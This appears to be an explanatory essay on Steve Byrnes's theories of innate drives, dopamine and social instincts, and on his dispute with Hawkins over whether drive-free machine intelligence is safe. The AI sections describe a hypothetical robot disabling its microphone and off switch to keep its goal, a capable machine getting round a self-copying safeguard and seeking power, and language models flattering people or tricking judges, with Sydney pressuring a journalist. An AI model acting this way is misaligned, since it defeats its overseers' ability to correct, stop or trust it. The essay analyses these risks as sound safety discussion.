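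Byrnes acknowledges that the rats might already have learned that salt is good when they need it, since they had probably been slightly short of sodium at some point and had eaten slightly salty food. If they applied this to a much stronger taste, the rule about salt was partly learned. Robinson and Berridge also note that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a lever as attractive. Neither possibility explains how a cue with a single stored value could change from bad to good without a new outcome.

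### Thirsty rats that didn't press the lever

An experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict the salt experiment. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Later they tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they did not know that sugar water would quench their thirst. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did press the lever much more.

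Byrnes thinks the main difference is timing. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water came as soon as the lever retracted. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to where the sugar water arrived and push open a flap. Byrnes proposes that forecasts of specific reactions, such as those to a taste, fade over a few seconds or steps, while the forecast of valence extends much further, so when the outcome is distant, only the forecast of valence is left, and it depends on past experience.

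One of Balleine's results supports this. He trained rats while they were hungry and tested them when they were full. They still pressed the lever often but were much less inclined to push open the flap to the food. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, when he ate watermelon and was later sick from drinking too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was near the stalls, and when he put some watermelon in his mouth he gagged.

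A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague shows how misleading behaviour can be. For some rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water. For others, it opened a door to plain water, and the door to the salt water opened by itself. When the rats later lacked sodium, both groups pressed the lever about equally, and how much they pressed depended on their need for salt. Their pressing evidently didn't depend on expecting the lever to produce salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself triggered a forecast of salt, which made the rats eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to press.

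He acknowledges that his framework doesn't predict which result an experiment will produce. The difference between salt and sugar might matter as much as the delay. He also marks his earlier essay on the salt experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as out of date and full of mistakes. In January 2026 he added that some bodily forecasts in humans seem to extend further ahead than the watermelon story suggests, since after gagging on the fruit Dickinson would probably have found even the thought of it sickening.

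Stored values alone can therefore explain the behavior of the thirsty rats, but not that of the salt-starved ones. Animals do rely on stored values, especially for actions whose results are several steps away, and this can lead them to work for things they no longer want. But they can also judge an expected outcome by their current needs, at least when the outcome is close.

### What does dopamine signal?

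Researchers still dispute the claim that dopamine signals a temporal-difference error. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive when an animal encounters them, but doesn't produce pleasure or the learning of what is rewarding. Their evidence included a study of rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum. These rats still made normal facial reactions to pleasant tastes and could learn to dislike a taste paired with illness.

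The salt experiment gives this view some support, because the lever became attractive before the rats could learn its new value. Robinson and Berridge also found that the lever and salt hunger together greatly increased a marker of recent activity in the midbrain region containing dopamine neurons. But dopamine could both motivate and teach. In the 2013 experiment with the sound and the light, Steinberg's rats still responded to the light in a later test without stimulation, so the dopamine had a lasting effect on what they learned.

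In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns what tends to follow a cue. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative, in which the animal starts from an important event, such as a drop of sugar, and learns what tends to come before it. The two methods can give different results. If a light comes before every drop of sugar but only half the lights are followed by sugar, the probability that a light came before a given drop is 1, while the probability that sugar will follow a given light is 0.5. On their theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

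In one test of the theory, mice were given drops of sugar at random times with no cue. The dopamine response to each drop grew over time, whereas on the standard account it should have stayed the same or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that box. The standard account could explain the growth if the mice were getting better at detecting each drop as it arrived, but it did not originally include that assumption.

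Lechen Qian, Uchida and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment that changed how informative a cue was. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, then began to get additional rewards between trials. The mice's dopamine response to the original odour fell when these rewards came without warning, but stayed the same when a second odour came before them. Qian and colleagues report that Jeong's theory didn't predict this difference, while temporal-difference learning did, provided that the model also assigned a value to the waiting time between trials. If rewards can arrive at any moment, waiting is already worth something, so the odour brings less of an improvement.

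This is a good defence, but it exposes a weakness. The predictions of temporal-difference learning depend on how the theorist divides an animal's experience into situations, and a critic may suspect that some division would fit almost any result. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training an artificial network with temporal-difference errors, which developed a similar division by itself.

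In 2026 Namboodiri's group reported a result that is harder to explain with the simplest version of the theory. Mice whose rewards came ten times further apart needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so learning took roughly the same total time. A learner with a fixed learning rate would improve by the same amount on each trial, however long the gaps. The theory can still explain the result if the learning rate depends on the time between rewards, but then it also has to explain what sets that rate. Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman had argued in 2023 that dopamine itself adjusts how fast mice learn from their actions.

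Dopamine may also have different functions in different parts of the brain. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported that dopamine in the rear part of the mouse striatum signalled how unexpected an action was, regardless of its value. Such a signal could strengthen a habit through repetition alone. The finding fits Byrnes's expectation that dopamine trains several kinds of predictor, and it counts against explaining all dopamine signals with one formula.

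Most of these theories still need innate drives. In Jeong and colleagues' theory, an animal must treat sugar as important before it can look for its causes, and a newborn can't have learned to do so. If Berridge and Robinson are right, the lower structures influence motivation more directly, by changing how attractive a cue is at that moment. Active inference is a more serious challenge to this view, because its supporters usually interpret dopamine as a measure of confidence in a plan, which leaves preferences inside the animal's model of the world. Existing recordings don't rule this out, because confidence often rises and falls with expected reward.

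Byrnes's own account of learned predictors depends more on the details, because it requires different groups of cells to receive separate training signals for the reactions they failed to forecast. He leaves open whether dopamine carries the error itself or a closely related signal, so most of the recent disputes don't affect his account. It would be a problem for him if the cells he thinks forecast cortisol, salivation or fear all received the same signal, because they could not then learn to forecast different things.

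## Can innate drives account for social and moral motives?

A woman hears on the phone that her friend has got the job he wanted, and she is delighted. When she learned to like a particular cake, her tongue detected the sugar, which gave her brainstem a signal to reward. The phone call provides no sugar, warmth or touch. If all motives come from innate drives, some circuit in her hypothalamus or brainstem must still respond to her friend's happiness, even though that circuit can't understand language.

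Genes can't attach a reward directly to the thought "my friend is happy" or to a cake shop, because people have to learn those concepts. Tying the reward to the right region of cortex wouldn't help much. Byrnes points out that hearing "Xiu thinks you're cute" involves the same kinds of data as hearing "Fang thinks you're cute", yet the two can feel completely different. He calls the difficulty of linking innate rewards to learned concepts the symbol grounding problem.

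He had been looking for a solution since 2019 and proposed one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The latest preprint version (2026) still describes it as a sketch.

### A brief echo of someone else's feeling

Byrnes's hypothesis starts with innate detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. He thinks they all switch on one signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). A predictor learns to forecast this signal from activity in the cortex, so the flag also comes on when a person just thinks about an absent friend.

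The flag carries no information about how the friend feels. Byrnes uses attention to explain how the steering subsystem gets that information. When a spider runs across the floor, the brainstem turns the eyes toward it and forces the cortex to stop daydreaming and think about the spider. The predictors therefore learn to signal alarm in response to spiders and not to the subject of the daydream. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem can also switch a predictor's learning on and off.

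He applies this to feelings. The cortex has a model of bodily feelings such as tension and pain, and one set of predictors uses this model to forecast the body's actual state. These predictors learn only while the person is attending to their own body, and what they learn is almost trivial, for example that a conscious feeling of tension goes with real tension.

Suppose Zoe walks into the room. The flag comes on and, for a fraction of a second, disconnects the cortex's model of feelings from the person's own body. The model settles into whatever fits the person's other thoughts, which are now about Zoe. If Zoe looks tense, the representation of tension becomes active, and a predictor responds as it would to the person's own tension. The flag lets the steering subsystem treat this response as information about Zoe. Learning is off, so the predictor isn't corrected when the person's own body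 turns out to be relaxed.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he thinks even that name may be too strong. The person needn't imagine Zoe's point of view, as long as their cortex associates Zoe with tension. Social instincts can therefore respond directly only to how other people seem to feel. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that fact, because it has no innate response to saxophones.

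Another circuit turns the echo into reward. Its output depends on whether the steering subsystem classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much the encounter raises physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that widens the pupils and quickens the heart. In simplified form,

reward = F × A × P,

where F runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, A is arousal, and P is the pleasure or displeasure that the other person seems to feel. Byrnes draws this as a diagram without numbers, so the following values are invented. Suppose a neighbour and a boss both have F = 0.8 and both seem fairly pleased, with P = 0.5. If meeting the neighbour gives A = 0.5 and meeting the boss gives A = 1, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.4. An enemy with F = −0.8 who seemed equally pleased would produce −0.2 at the neighbour's level of arousal.

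Byrnes leaves open how the brain sets F. Someone who brings food when a person is hungry may come to count as more of a friend, but Byrnes expects many other innate circuits to affect F too.

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
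|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

Sympathy reward makes a man feel better when he hears that his sister's migraine has gone. A cook gets approval reward when a guest tastes her food, looks up at her and smiles. Both rewards can be negative, as when the migraine returns or the guest grimaces. The signs flip with enemies, so a man may enjoy hearing that his rival's car has broken down or annoying the rival to his face.

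Byrnes now thinks that wanting to be liked follows from when the circuit for sympathy is most active, though he originally thought it would need its own circuit. Eye contact sets off the innate detectors especially strongly, and a person who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's pleasure or displeasure is likely to be about oneself. This would also explain why some people crave admiration but have little compassion. If someone hardly reacts to a stranger at the edge of their vision but reacts strongly to eye contact, most of their social rewards will come from people who are thinking about them.

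Sympathy reward doesn't always lead to kindness. A person who feels bad because a friend is suffering can relieve the feeling by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or coming to see the friend as an enemy. Byrnes thinks approval reward partly explains why people don't always look away, since they like to imagine that others would admire their compassion.

Byrnes thinks imagined approval plays a large part in morality. A boy whose friends admire honesty gets a small reward from picturing their reaction when he tells the truth, even if they never find out. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers whether this motive would last without some chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. But people also behave well because of how they would look to Jesus or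 to a cartoon character, even though neither is likely to expose them to their friends.

Some moral motives fit this scheme less easily. Prinz's *Against Empathy* argues that moral judgments involve emotions such as anger and disgust, and that empathy is neither necessary for these judgments nor what motivates them. Byrnes can attribute much moral anger to approval reward and to hostility toward enemies. These explain less clearly why someone would feel disgust at a private act that harms nobody, though the person may have learned the disgust from others, or it may come from another innate circuit.

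Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, treats pride, shame and guilt as separate adaptations. On his account, pride encourages acts that others value, shame limits the damage when others learn something discreditable, and guilt repairs harm done to someone who matters. Andrea Estrada (2018), reporting on related research for the University of California, Santa Barbara, quotes him describing pride as an internal reward. This is close to approval reward, but evolution might have built three mechanisms where Byrnes proposes one. Byrnes considers his single circuit elegant but concedes that there could equally have been two, three or seven.

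### What is conjecture

Byrnes says he is less confident about the later parts of the hypothesis. He is sure about the symbol grounding problem, the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the parts on attention and the echo. He calls the circuit that produces compassion and spite much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. No one has identified the cells that represent the flag, or those that represent friend and enemy. He guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour.

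He has also changed his mind about important details. He used to think that people want admiration from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from anyone whose company feels high-stakes. In June 2026 he added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that little of it was still worth reading. These revisions mostly made the theory fit everyday experience better. Revising a hypothesis this way is reasonable, but the same experience can't then serve as an independent test of it.

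### Cells that track company

Experiments on mice support a simpler part of the proposal, that animals have an innate need for company. Gillian Matthews, Kay Tye and colleagues (2016) compared dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a region of the brainstem, between mice kept alone for 24 hours and mice kept in groups. Isolation strengthened the excitatory connections onto these neurons and made the neurons respond more strongly when a mouse met another mouse.

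The team also used light to control the cells. Activating them made mice spend more time near another mouse, but the mice avoided places where they received the stimulation. Inhibiting the cells reduced the extra sociability that normally follows isolation. The cells therefore seem to produce an unpleasant state that company relieves, much as food relieves hunger. The effects of stimulation were stronger in dominant mice, so an animal's social position affects how the circuit works.

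In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus. One group, active while a mouse was isolated, promoted social contact. The other, which became active when the mouse rejoined its companions, signaled social satiety. The researchers also separated mice with a divider that let them see, hear and smell each other but not touch. Once reunited, these mice sought contact as if they had been alone, so touch seems necessary to satisfy the social need.

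An innate circuit can respond to touch without information about what another animal feels. A mouse could have both groups of cells and still be indifferent to its companions' suffering. These experiments make innate social drives plausible, but they don't address the symbol grounding problem that Byrnes is trying to solve.

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) let rats free another rat from a narrow tube. The rats freed strangers from a strain they had lived with, but generally not strangers from an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. This fits the idea that experience determines which rats trigger a friend signal. But Byrnes admits that rats could behave this way without echoing the other rat's feelings, both in this study and in a similar one where rats chose a path that gave a companion food. They might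 simply have an innate liking for the squeaks of a contented rat.

### Does empathy come free?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks empathy needs no special circuit. In an argument quoted in Byrnes's reply, *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he says the brain has to estimate the reward of situations it has never experienced, so it generalises from similar ones. "I am being hugged" and "Ahmed is being hugged" share much of their representation in the cortex, so some of the value of one's own hugs should spread to Ahmed's. Evolution could then strengthen this effect toward relatives or weaken it toward rivals.

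Byrnes answers that tofu and feta are similar too, but liking one doesn't make an adult like the other, because people soon learn the difference by tasting them. In a small model invented to illustrate his point, the value of a hug is the sum of two learned weights, one for "a hug is happening" and one for "it is happening to me". Both start at 0, the reward for being hugged is 1, and each weight changes by half of any prediction error.

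After the child's first hug, both weights are 0.5, so the child values someone else's hug at 0.5. This is Millidge's empathy by default. But watching the hug brings no reward, so the error is −0.5 and the value falls to 0.25. Watching another reduces it to 0.125. The child's own later hugs raise this value again, but by less as learning continues, and eventually all the weight is on "it is happening to me".

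One of Byrnes's readers objected that other people's happiness does predict reward for a child, because contented parents are more likely to feed and comfort it. Byrnes replied that people drop many childhood habits once circumstances change. He had learned as a child that he wasn't allowed to drive, but he drove without a second thought as soon as he was old enough. The reader answered that being nice to people still brings rewards in most adult settings. I think this is a good objection when the other person can return the favour, but it doesn't explain why anyone cares about a stranger they will never meet again.

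Byrnes's argument works against the simplest version of empathy by default, in which ordinary learning corrects every mistake. But his own hypothesis also depends on the overlap between a person's own feelings and other people's, and adds a mechanism that stops learning at the crucial moment so that the overlap lasts. If Millidge added a similar mechanism, the two accounts would differ mainly in how much machinery had to evolve.

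### Values learned from simple rewards

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, gives learning a larger role. In their account, crude innate rewards gradually build up many "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. A toddler rewarded by the taste of juice learns first to grab juice in view, then to look for it, and later to plan how to get it. Caring about people could grow in a similar way from the rewards of warmth, food and smiling faces.

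Byrnes agrees that the cortex learns from scratch, that the innate reward function is fairly simple, and that adult values are far more complicated. But he argues that a simple reward function can still be decisive, as it is for a chess program, and that a learned desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If kindness began as a way to get food, it should fade in an adult who can buy food.

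A shard theorist can reply that people protect their values. Someone who loves their children will refuse a drug that would make them stop, however pleasant, and will avoid situations that might weaken the love. This is a good reason to doubt that values always disappear without continuing reward. It does less to explain how people came to care about others strongly enough to protect that concern. The two sides could also agree on sympathy reward, since shard theory doesn't say which simple rewards evolution supplied.

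### Learning from culture

People in different societies admire different things, which suggests that much of morality is cultural. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. On one version of this view, people come to value a rule for its own sake, without needing approval for following it.

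Byrnes replies that innate drives don't specify the rules. Approval reward makes a 13-year-old want to impress admired 17-year-olds, whether those older teenagers value honesty or baggy jeans. This explains why norms vary and why people copy some groups and ignore others. It also fits cultural learning well, because people learn from their culture more easily if they care about approval.

Punishment is harder to explain. One reader pointed out that punishing a liar earns approval only if people already see such punishment as a sign of honesty, so approval can't have started the practice. Byrnes suggested that people first got angry at those who directly harmed them. Observers learned that anger at an act shows disapproval of it, and people could then win approval by showing anger at violations of a norm. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on how a person comes to count as an enemy,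 which Byrnes hasn't worked out.

### Are emotions built from concepts?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett questions whether there are innate circuits for emotions. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain constructs emotions such as anger and guilt by using learned concepts to interpret sensations from the body. As evidence, she points out that no emotion has a consistent facial expression or bodily pattern. People often don't scowl when they are angry, for example, and they scowl for many other reasons. She does accept that people have basic feelings of pleasantness and arousal from birth.

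Byrnes concedes that signals in the brainstem never correspond exactly to emotion words, and says he uses the words for lack of better ones. This answers most of the objection. His theory doesn't require an innate circuit for compassion as English speakers understand it, only one that makes another person's apparent pleasure rewarding. People in different cultures could divide the results into emotions differently.

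Some disagreement remains about how specific the innate circuits are. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues found that stimulating cells in the hypothalamus of male mice made the mice attack other males, females and even an inflated glove. This response is more specific than a general state of unpleasant arousal. Barrett can rightly reply that attacking isn't the same as feeling angry, but Byrnes's account requires circuits that influence behaviour and learning, whatever the animal feels.

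### Psychopathy as evidence

People with psychopathy often understand what others feel, yet have little concern or guilt. This suggests that modelling other people isn't enough to produce caring. Byrnes attributes the weak concern and guilt to unusually low physiological arousal. In the equation above, a low A reduces both sympathy and approval reward, while hunger and most other drives keep their usual strength.

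There is some evidence that extreme callousness is partly inherited. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins and estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. Many psychopaths may still learn their antisocial behaviour through abuse in childhood, as one of Byrnes's readers suggested. Heritability also doesn't show that a dedicated social circuit is responsible, because a gene could affect attention, fear or learning in general.

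Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues (2013) scanned offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands touching affectionately or painfully. Brain areas involved in the offenders' own actions and feelings responded less than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to empathise, the difference became much smaller. This fits both Byrnes's idea of an automatic trigger that is weak in psychopathy and the idea that these men can empathise but have learned not to bother.

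Another problem with the low-arousal explanation is that psychopaths' weak reactions aren't limited to other people's feelings. In the 1960s, Robert Hare found that psychopathic prisoners sweated less than others while waiting for an electric shock. Byrnes has suggested that arousal may make all good things seem better and all bad things worse. If so, low arousal should weaken many other desires as well, and psychopathy would no longer be an example of missing social rewards alone. It is still useful evidence that someone can understand people without caring about them.

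### How to tell the accounts apart

The most direct test would be to find the cells that carry the flag. Byrnes suggests identifying an innate detector, such as the one for faces, then examining each group of cells it connects to. The cells carrying the flag should become active when an animal sees, hears or smells another of its kind, or expects to meet one. Silencing them should make the animal indifferent to a companion's distress, even if it could still recognise the companion and predict its behaviour. If the animal still showed concern, empathy by default would look more likely.

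Another test would use a drug that suppresses brief surges of arousal. If Byrnes's account of psychopathy is right, the drug should reduce helping and the wish for approval more than it reduces hunger. An equal reduction in all three would count against that account, though not necessarily against sympathy reward.

Researchers could test whether sympathy comes from an innate reward or learned self-interest by raising animals with normal companionship but ensuring that a companion's pleasure never predicted any benefit to the animals themselves. Shard theory without an innate sympathy reward implies that the animals should grow up indifferent to their companions' pleasure, while Byrnes's hypothesis implies that they should still work to please them. But play, warmth and touch are themselves rewarding, so an experimenter probably couldn't remove every benefit of a happy companion without also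 removing the companionship.

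## Would a machine neocortex without innate drives be harmless?

If innate drives are the source of all human motives, including kind ones, then a machine with an artificial neocortex and no drives should have no motives. Hawkins finds this reassuring. In *A Thousand Brains*, he concludes that intelligent machines won't threaten humanity's survival unless people build the threat into them.

### Hawkins's argument

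The argument begins with a definition of intelligence that doesn't include motives. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jeff Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and says that people are smarter the more sophisticated their model is. With a good model, someone can work out what a button will probably do before pressing it.

He then compares the model to a map. People can use a map to do good or harm, but "a map has no motivations on its own", and he thinks the same is true of the neocortex. In humans the drives come from the old brain, which engineers would have no reason to copy, so a machine would have motives only if its designers deliberately added them. Self-replication is the other property he considers dangerous, and he thinks a machine would want to copy itself only if someone designed it to.

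Hawkins thinks machines should have some goals. He writes that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. His argument therefore also depends on designers choosing sensible goals and adding safeguards. His example of a safeguard is his car, which normally obeys the pedals but brakes by itself if he is about to hit something.

He also considers the fear that a machine will pursue a request so single-mindedly that nobody can stop it. He thinks this would require two improbable things. The machine would have to accept its first request and ignore all later ones, and it would have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or have some other way to defeat every attempt to stop it.

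He does accept some risks. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could use them for blackmail, so he would bar machines from launching a missile alone, as we already bar people. He discussed the difference between bad outcomes and existential risk with the writer Sam Harris in *The Future of Intelligence* (July 2021). *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the conversation, quotes him as saying that people could make bad computers, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". He added that he worries about the subject a lot and doesn't want to do something stupid.

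### Harris's reply

Harris argued that machines will think so much faster than people that even their makers won't understand what is going on inside them. He said there must be countless ways to get into serious danger by accident with a system that complicated.

This counts against the premise about designers, who can't easily check the goals and safeguards of a system they don't understand. It doesn't refute the comparison with a map, since even a fast, complicated map has no goals. Hawkins answered that people who fear intelligent machines are thinking of how humans have treated animals and one another. That is a fair reply to people who expect machines to inherit human cruelty, but Harris was worried about mistakes. The blogger objected that "we don't do that" relies on social norms, which can break down. Even if the norms hold, well-meaning designers can still make errors.

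### Why a useful machine needs more than a map

Byrnes accepts most of Hawkins's picture of the brain, including the separation of goals from intelligence. He objects that people will want machines that do things, and that such machines need drives as well as a learner. The safety of the learner alone therefore tells us little about whether the machines people build will be safe.

Byrnes starts from a scene in Hawkins's book. The old brain signals hunger, and the neocortex finds two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them. The old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that make the neocortex drop the route across the field. Byrnes thinks an engineer could build a similar machine, with one part that proposes plans and another that judges them, but someone has to write the code for the part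 that judges.

If the judge understood the world as well as the neocortex does, it would need motives of its own, and the designers would face the original problem again. Byrnes therefore assumes that it will be a fairly simple program. Suppose the Mars robots need an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant they don't have. The judge has no concept of a lubricant, yet it must favour the thoughts that might lead to one. It could do this by working backward from the colony, which it already approves of, learning to approve of whatever activity in the artificial neocortex represents the oxygen machine, then the gear, then the lubricant, much as a person's liking for cake spreads to the bakery. The robots would soon have many learned wants that no programmer had written or checked.

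One of Byrnes's readers suggested that the judge could be a trained neural network that was complicated enough to recognise good plans but had no motives. Byrnes agreed this was possible but asked what examples the designers would train it on.

Designers could instead leave the judge out and use the learner only to answer questions. Byrnes was enthusiastic about this idea for a month or two but now doubts it, partly because people want robots and won't settle for an adviser. He also thinks a learner without rewards would be bad at hard problems. Suppose a machine can press a left or a right button, and it presses whichever one it predicts it will press. Either prediction would make itself true, so training for accuracy can't teach the machine which button to choose. Byrnes thinks the same applies to choices about how to think, such as whether to break a problem into parts or give up on a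 dead end. People learn to make these choices well because some thoughts are more rewarding than others.

He isn't certain about this and says he wouldn't want to discourage others from working on the idea. If he is wrong, a powerful adviser without drives might be possible, and it would have no reason of its own to resist being switched off. It could still do harm. If it forecast that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure, even though a forecast that the bank was safe might also have come true. A machine trained only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the harmless forecast. This danger is much smaller than that of a machine with plans of its own, so Hawkins's comparison with a map has some merit for such an adviser, but it doesn't apply to the robots he wants to send to Mars.

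### How fetching coffee can lead to self-protection

Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that obeys its first request and ignores later ones. Probably nobody would do so on purpose, but the usual reply is that an ordinary goal could lead a machine to behave this way.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. An agent can achieve most goals more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its present goals and has plenty of resources. People generally credit the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot told to fetch coffee.

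Suppose this robot gives a value of 1 to delivering coffee and 0 to everything else. It sees its owner coming and predicts, with 90 percent confidence, that she is about to ask for tea instead. Once she does, it will want to fetch tea, and the coffee will never arrive. If the robot keeps its microphone on, the expected value is therefore

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

If the robot switches the microphone off, it won't hear the new request and will certainly deliver the coffee, so the value is 1. It evaluates both plans by its present goal, because it hasn't received the new one yet, so it switches the microphone off. The same calculation would lead it to disable its off switch, since a robot that is off can't fetch anything. Neither decision involves a fear of death, and both would be the same if the original goal were to fetch a newspaper.

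The result depends on the goal. Suppose the robot instead gives a value of 1 to bringing whatever its owner wants at the time. With the microphone on, it hears about the tea and scores 1. With the microphone off, it brings coffee, which she wants only one time in ten, so it scores 0.1 on average. Byrnes agrees that some objectives of this kind avoid the problem, and that it is too strong to claim that a machine will resist being stopped whatever its objective. Hawkins could reply that any sensible designer would choose the obedient version. The designer would still have to install that goal precisely in a system that learns most of its wants, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this reliably.

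Safeguards like the car's brakes run into a similar difficulty. A small program could block any attempt by a machine to copy its own source code. This would be useful early on, while the machine is still learning and might copy itself by accident. But if the machine became highly intelligent and had a reason to copy itself, it would look for a way around this much simpler program, whereas a car doesn't try to get around its brakes. Byrnes would include such safeguards anyway, but he expects them to keep working only if the machine also wants them to work, in which case it might even repair them when they broke.

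Hawkins also considers it improbable that a machine could gain control of enough of the world to prevent anyone from stopping it, and this argument weakens that claim less. Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to seek power but not the power itself. The owner of a kitchen robot can still unplug it when its microphone is off. But the two events Hawkins considers improbable aren't independent, because a machine with a reason to resist interference also has a reason to acquire the means to do so. How far it would get depends on its abilities and on what people have connected it to, and neither can be determined from a theory of the neocortex.

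### Whose idea is it to thwart the old brain?

*A Thousand Brains* has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins plainly approves. Byrnes thinks this contradicts the comparison of the neocortex to a map. If the neocortex has no more motives than a map does, it can't want to overrule the old brain. In his view, Hawkins assigns hunger and lust to the old brain but treats nobler aims, such as the pursuit of knowledge, as if they belonged to the neocortex.

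Byrnes asks why someone who values freedom cares about that rather than, say, measuring the distances between pebbles on the pavement. They might answer that freedom leads to something else they value, but the same question applies to that. The explanation has to end with something that simply feels good or bad, and he thinks only an innate drive can supply that feeling.

The charge fits the book better than it fits what Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. There he said that parts of the brain outside the neocortex are heavily involved in emotion and social life, including when people support others and when they are greedy. Like Byrnes, he linked both generosity and greed to those parts. Hawkins could also defend the book by saying that "thwart" is shorthand for the neocortex finding ways to satisfy some drives that frustrate others or keep genes from being passed on, as when people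 use contraception.

If noble aims came with the neocortex, a machine neocortex might be decent without its designers' help. But if they come from the drives, an engineer who leaves out the old brain leaves out compassion as well as aggression. When someone later adds goals to make the machine useful, no concern for people will restrain it unless the designers add that too.

Byrnes also uses Hawkins himself as an example. Hawkins has a neocortex trained by an old brain, dislikes some of the urges the old brain produces, and recommends outwitting it. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can write this and still see no danger in giving machines a similar motivation system. The comparison is good even if Hawkins is right about the source of his noble aims, because either way a capable learner has come to oppose part of the system that was supposed to direct it.

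### What language models learn from people

Large language models seem to offer a test of Hawkins's claim, because they have no hunger or pain and most of their training consists of prediction. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes this training with a 2016 comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning by prediction is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, and finally by reinforcement.

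But people with drives wrote most of the text these models learn from. Byrnes describes a model that has finished only the prediction stage of training. Given the words "I'm cold", it may well continue with a plan to put on a coat, even though it has never been cold, because people who write that they are cold often put one on. He doesn't count this as a true goal yet. If developers connect the model to tools, though, the same expectations can become actions that pursue a goal.

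A person can learn to predict that a colleague will lose his temper without becoming more likely to lose her own. In a language model, however, the prediction of the next word is also what the model writes. The model therefore lacks the separation Hawkins relies on between modeling the world and deciding how to act.

Byrnes published two essays about this, on 24 July and 10 August 2026. In the second, *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*, he argues that each training method tends to produce its own kind of bad behaviour.

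| What training rewards or corrects | Typical bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| Matching text written by people | Any human vice |
| Approval from people | Flattery |
| Passing an automatic check | Ruthless pursuit of the literal target |
| Approval from another language model | Tricking the judge |

His main example of the first kind is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released with its Bing search engine in 2023. According to Byrnes, its developers trained it entirely by imitation, without any reinforcement learning. It acted proud, defensive and spiteful, and it tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. A reader replied that other models of the time also learned from human text but behaved much better, so imitation alone doesn't explain Sydney's strange behavior. The reader is right, but if Byrnes is correct about the training, a system that had learned only to predict still acted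 as if it were jealous, although nobody had deliberately made it act that way.

This doesn't refute Hawkins's claim about the neocortex, because the jealousy came from the training text. A learner that had studied only rocks and weather might have shown nothing like it. Likewise, a language model's politeness and helpfulness aren't evidence that intelligence without drives is safe, because the model may have copied them from people.

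### How much does reinforcement learning change?

Reinforcement learning makes the test worse because it adds a reward function, so the model is no longer a learner with nothing steering it. How much this matters depends on how much of the finished model comes from each stage of training.

In the July essay, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes argues that most of a model's abilities still come from imitation. One reason is that imitation can supply far more information than reinforcement. If a model writes a 10,000-word solution and an automatic checker marks it right or wrong, the mark carries at most 1 bit. If the model instead learned to predict a text of the same length, and each word taught it 1 bit, it would receive 10,000 bits. Byrnes says that even if reinforcement took half the computation, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information.

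He also measures each stage by how far it improves the odds of success. With invented numbers, suppose an untrained model has a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of solving a problem, imitation raises this to 0.001, and reinforcement raises it to 0.9. In bits, the two improvements are

log₂(0.001 / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 and log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10.

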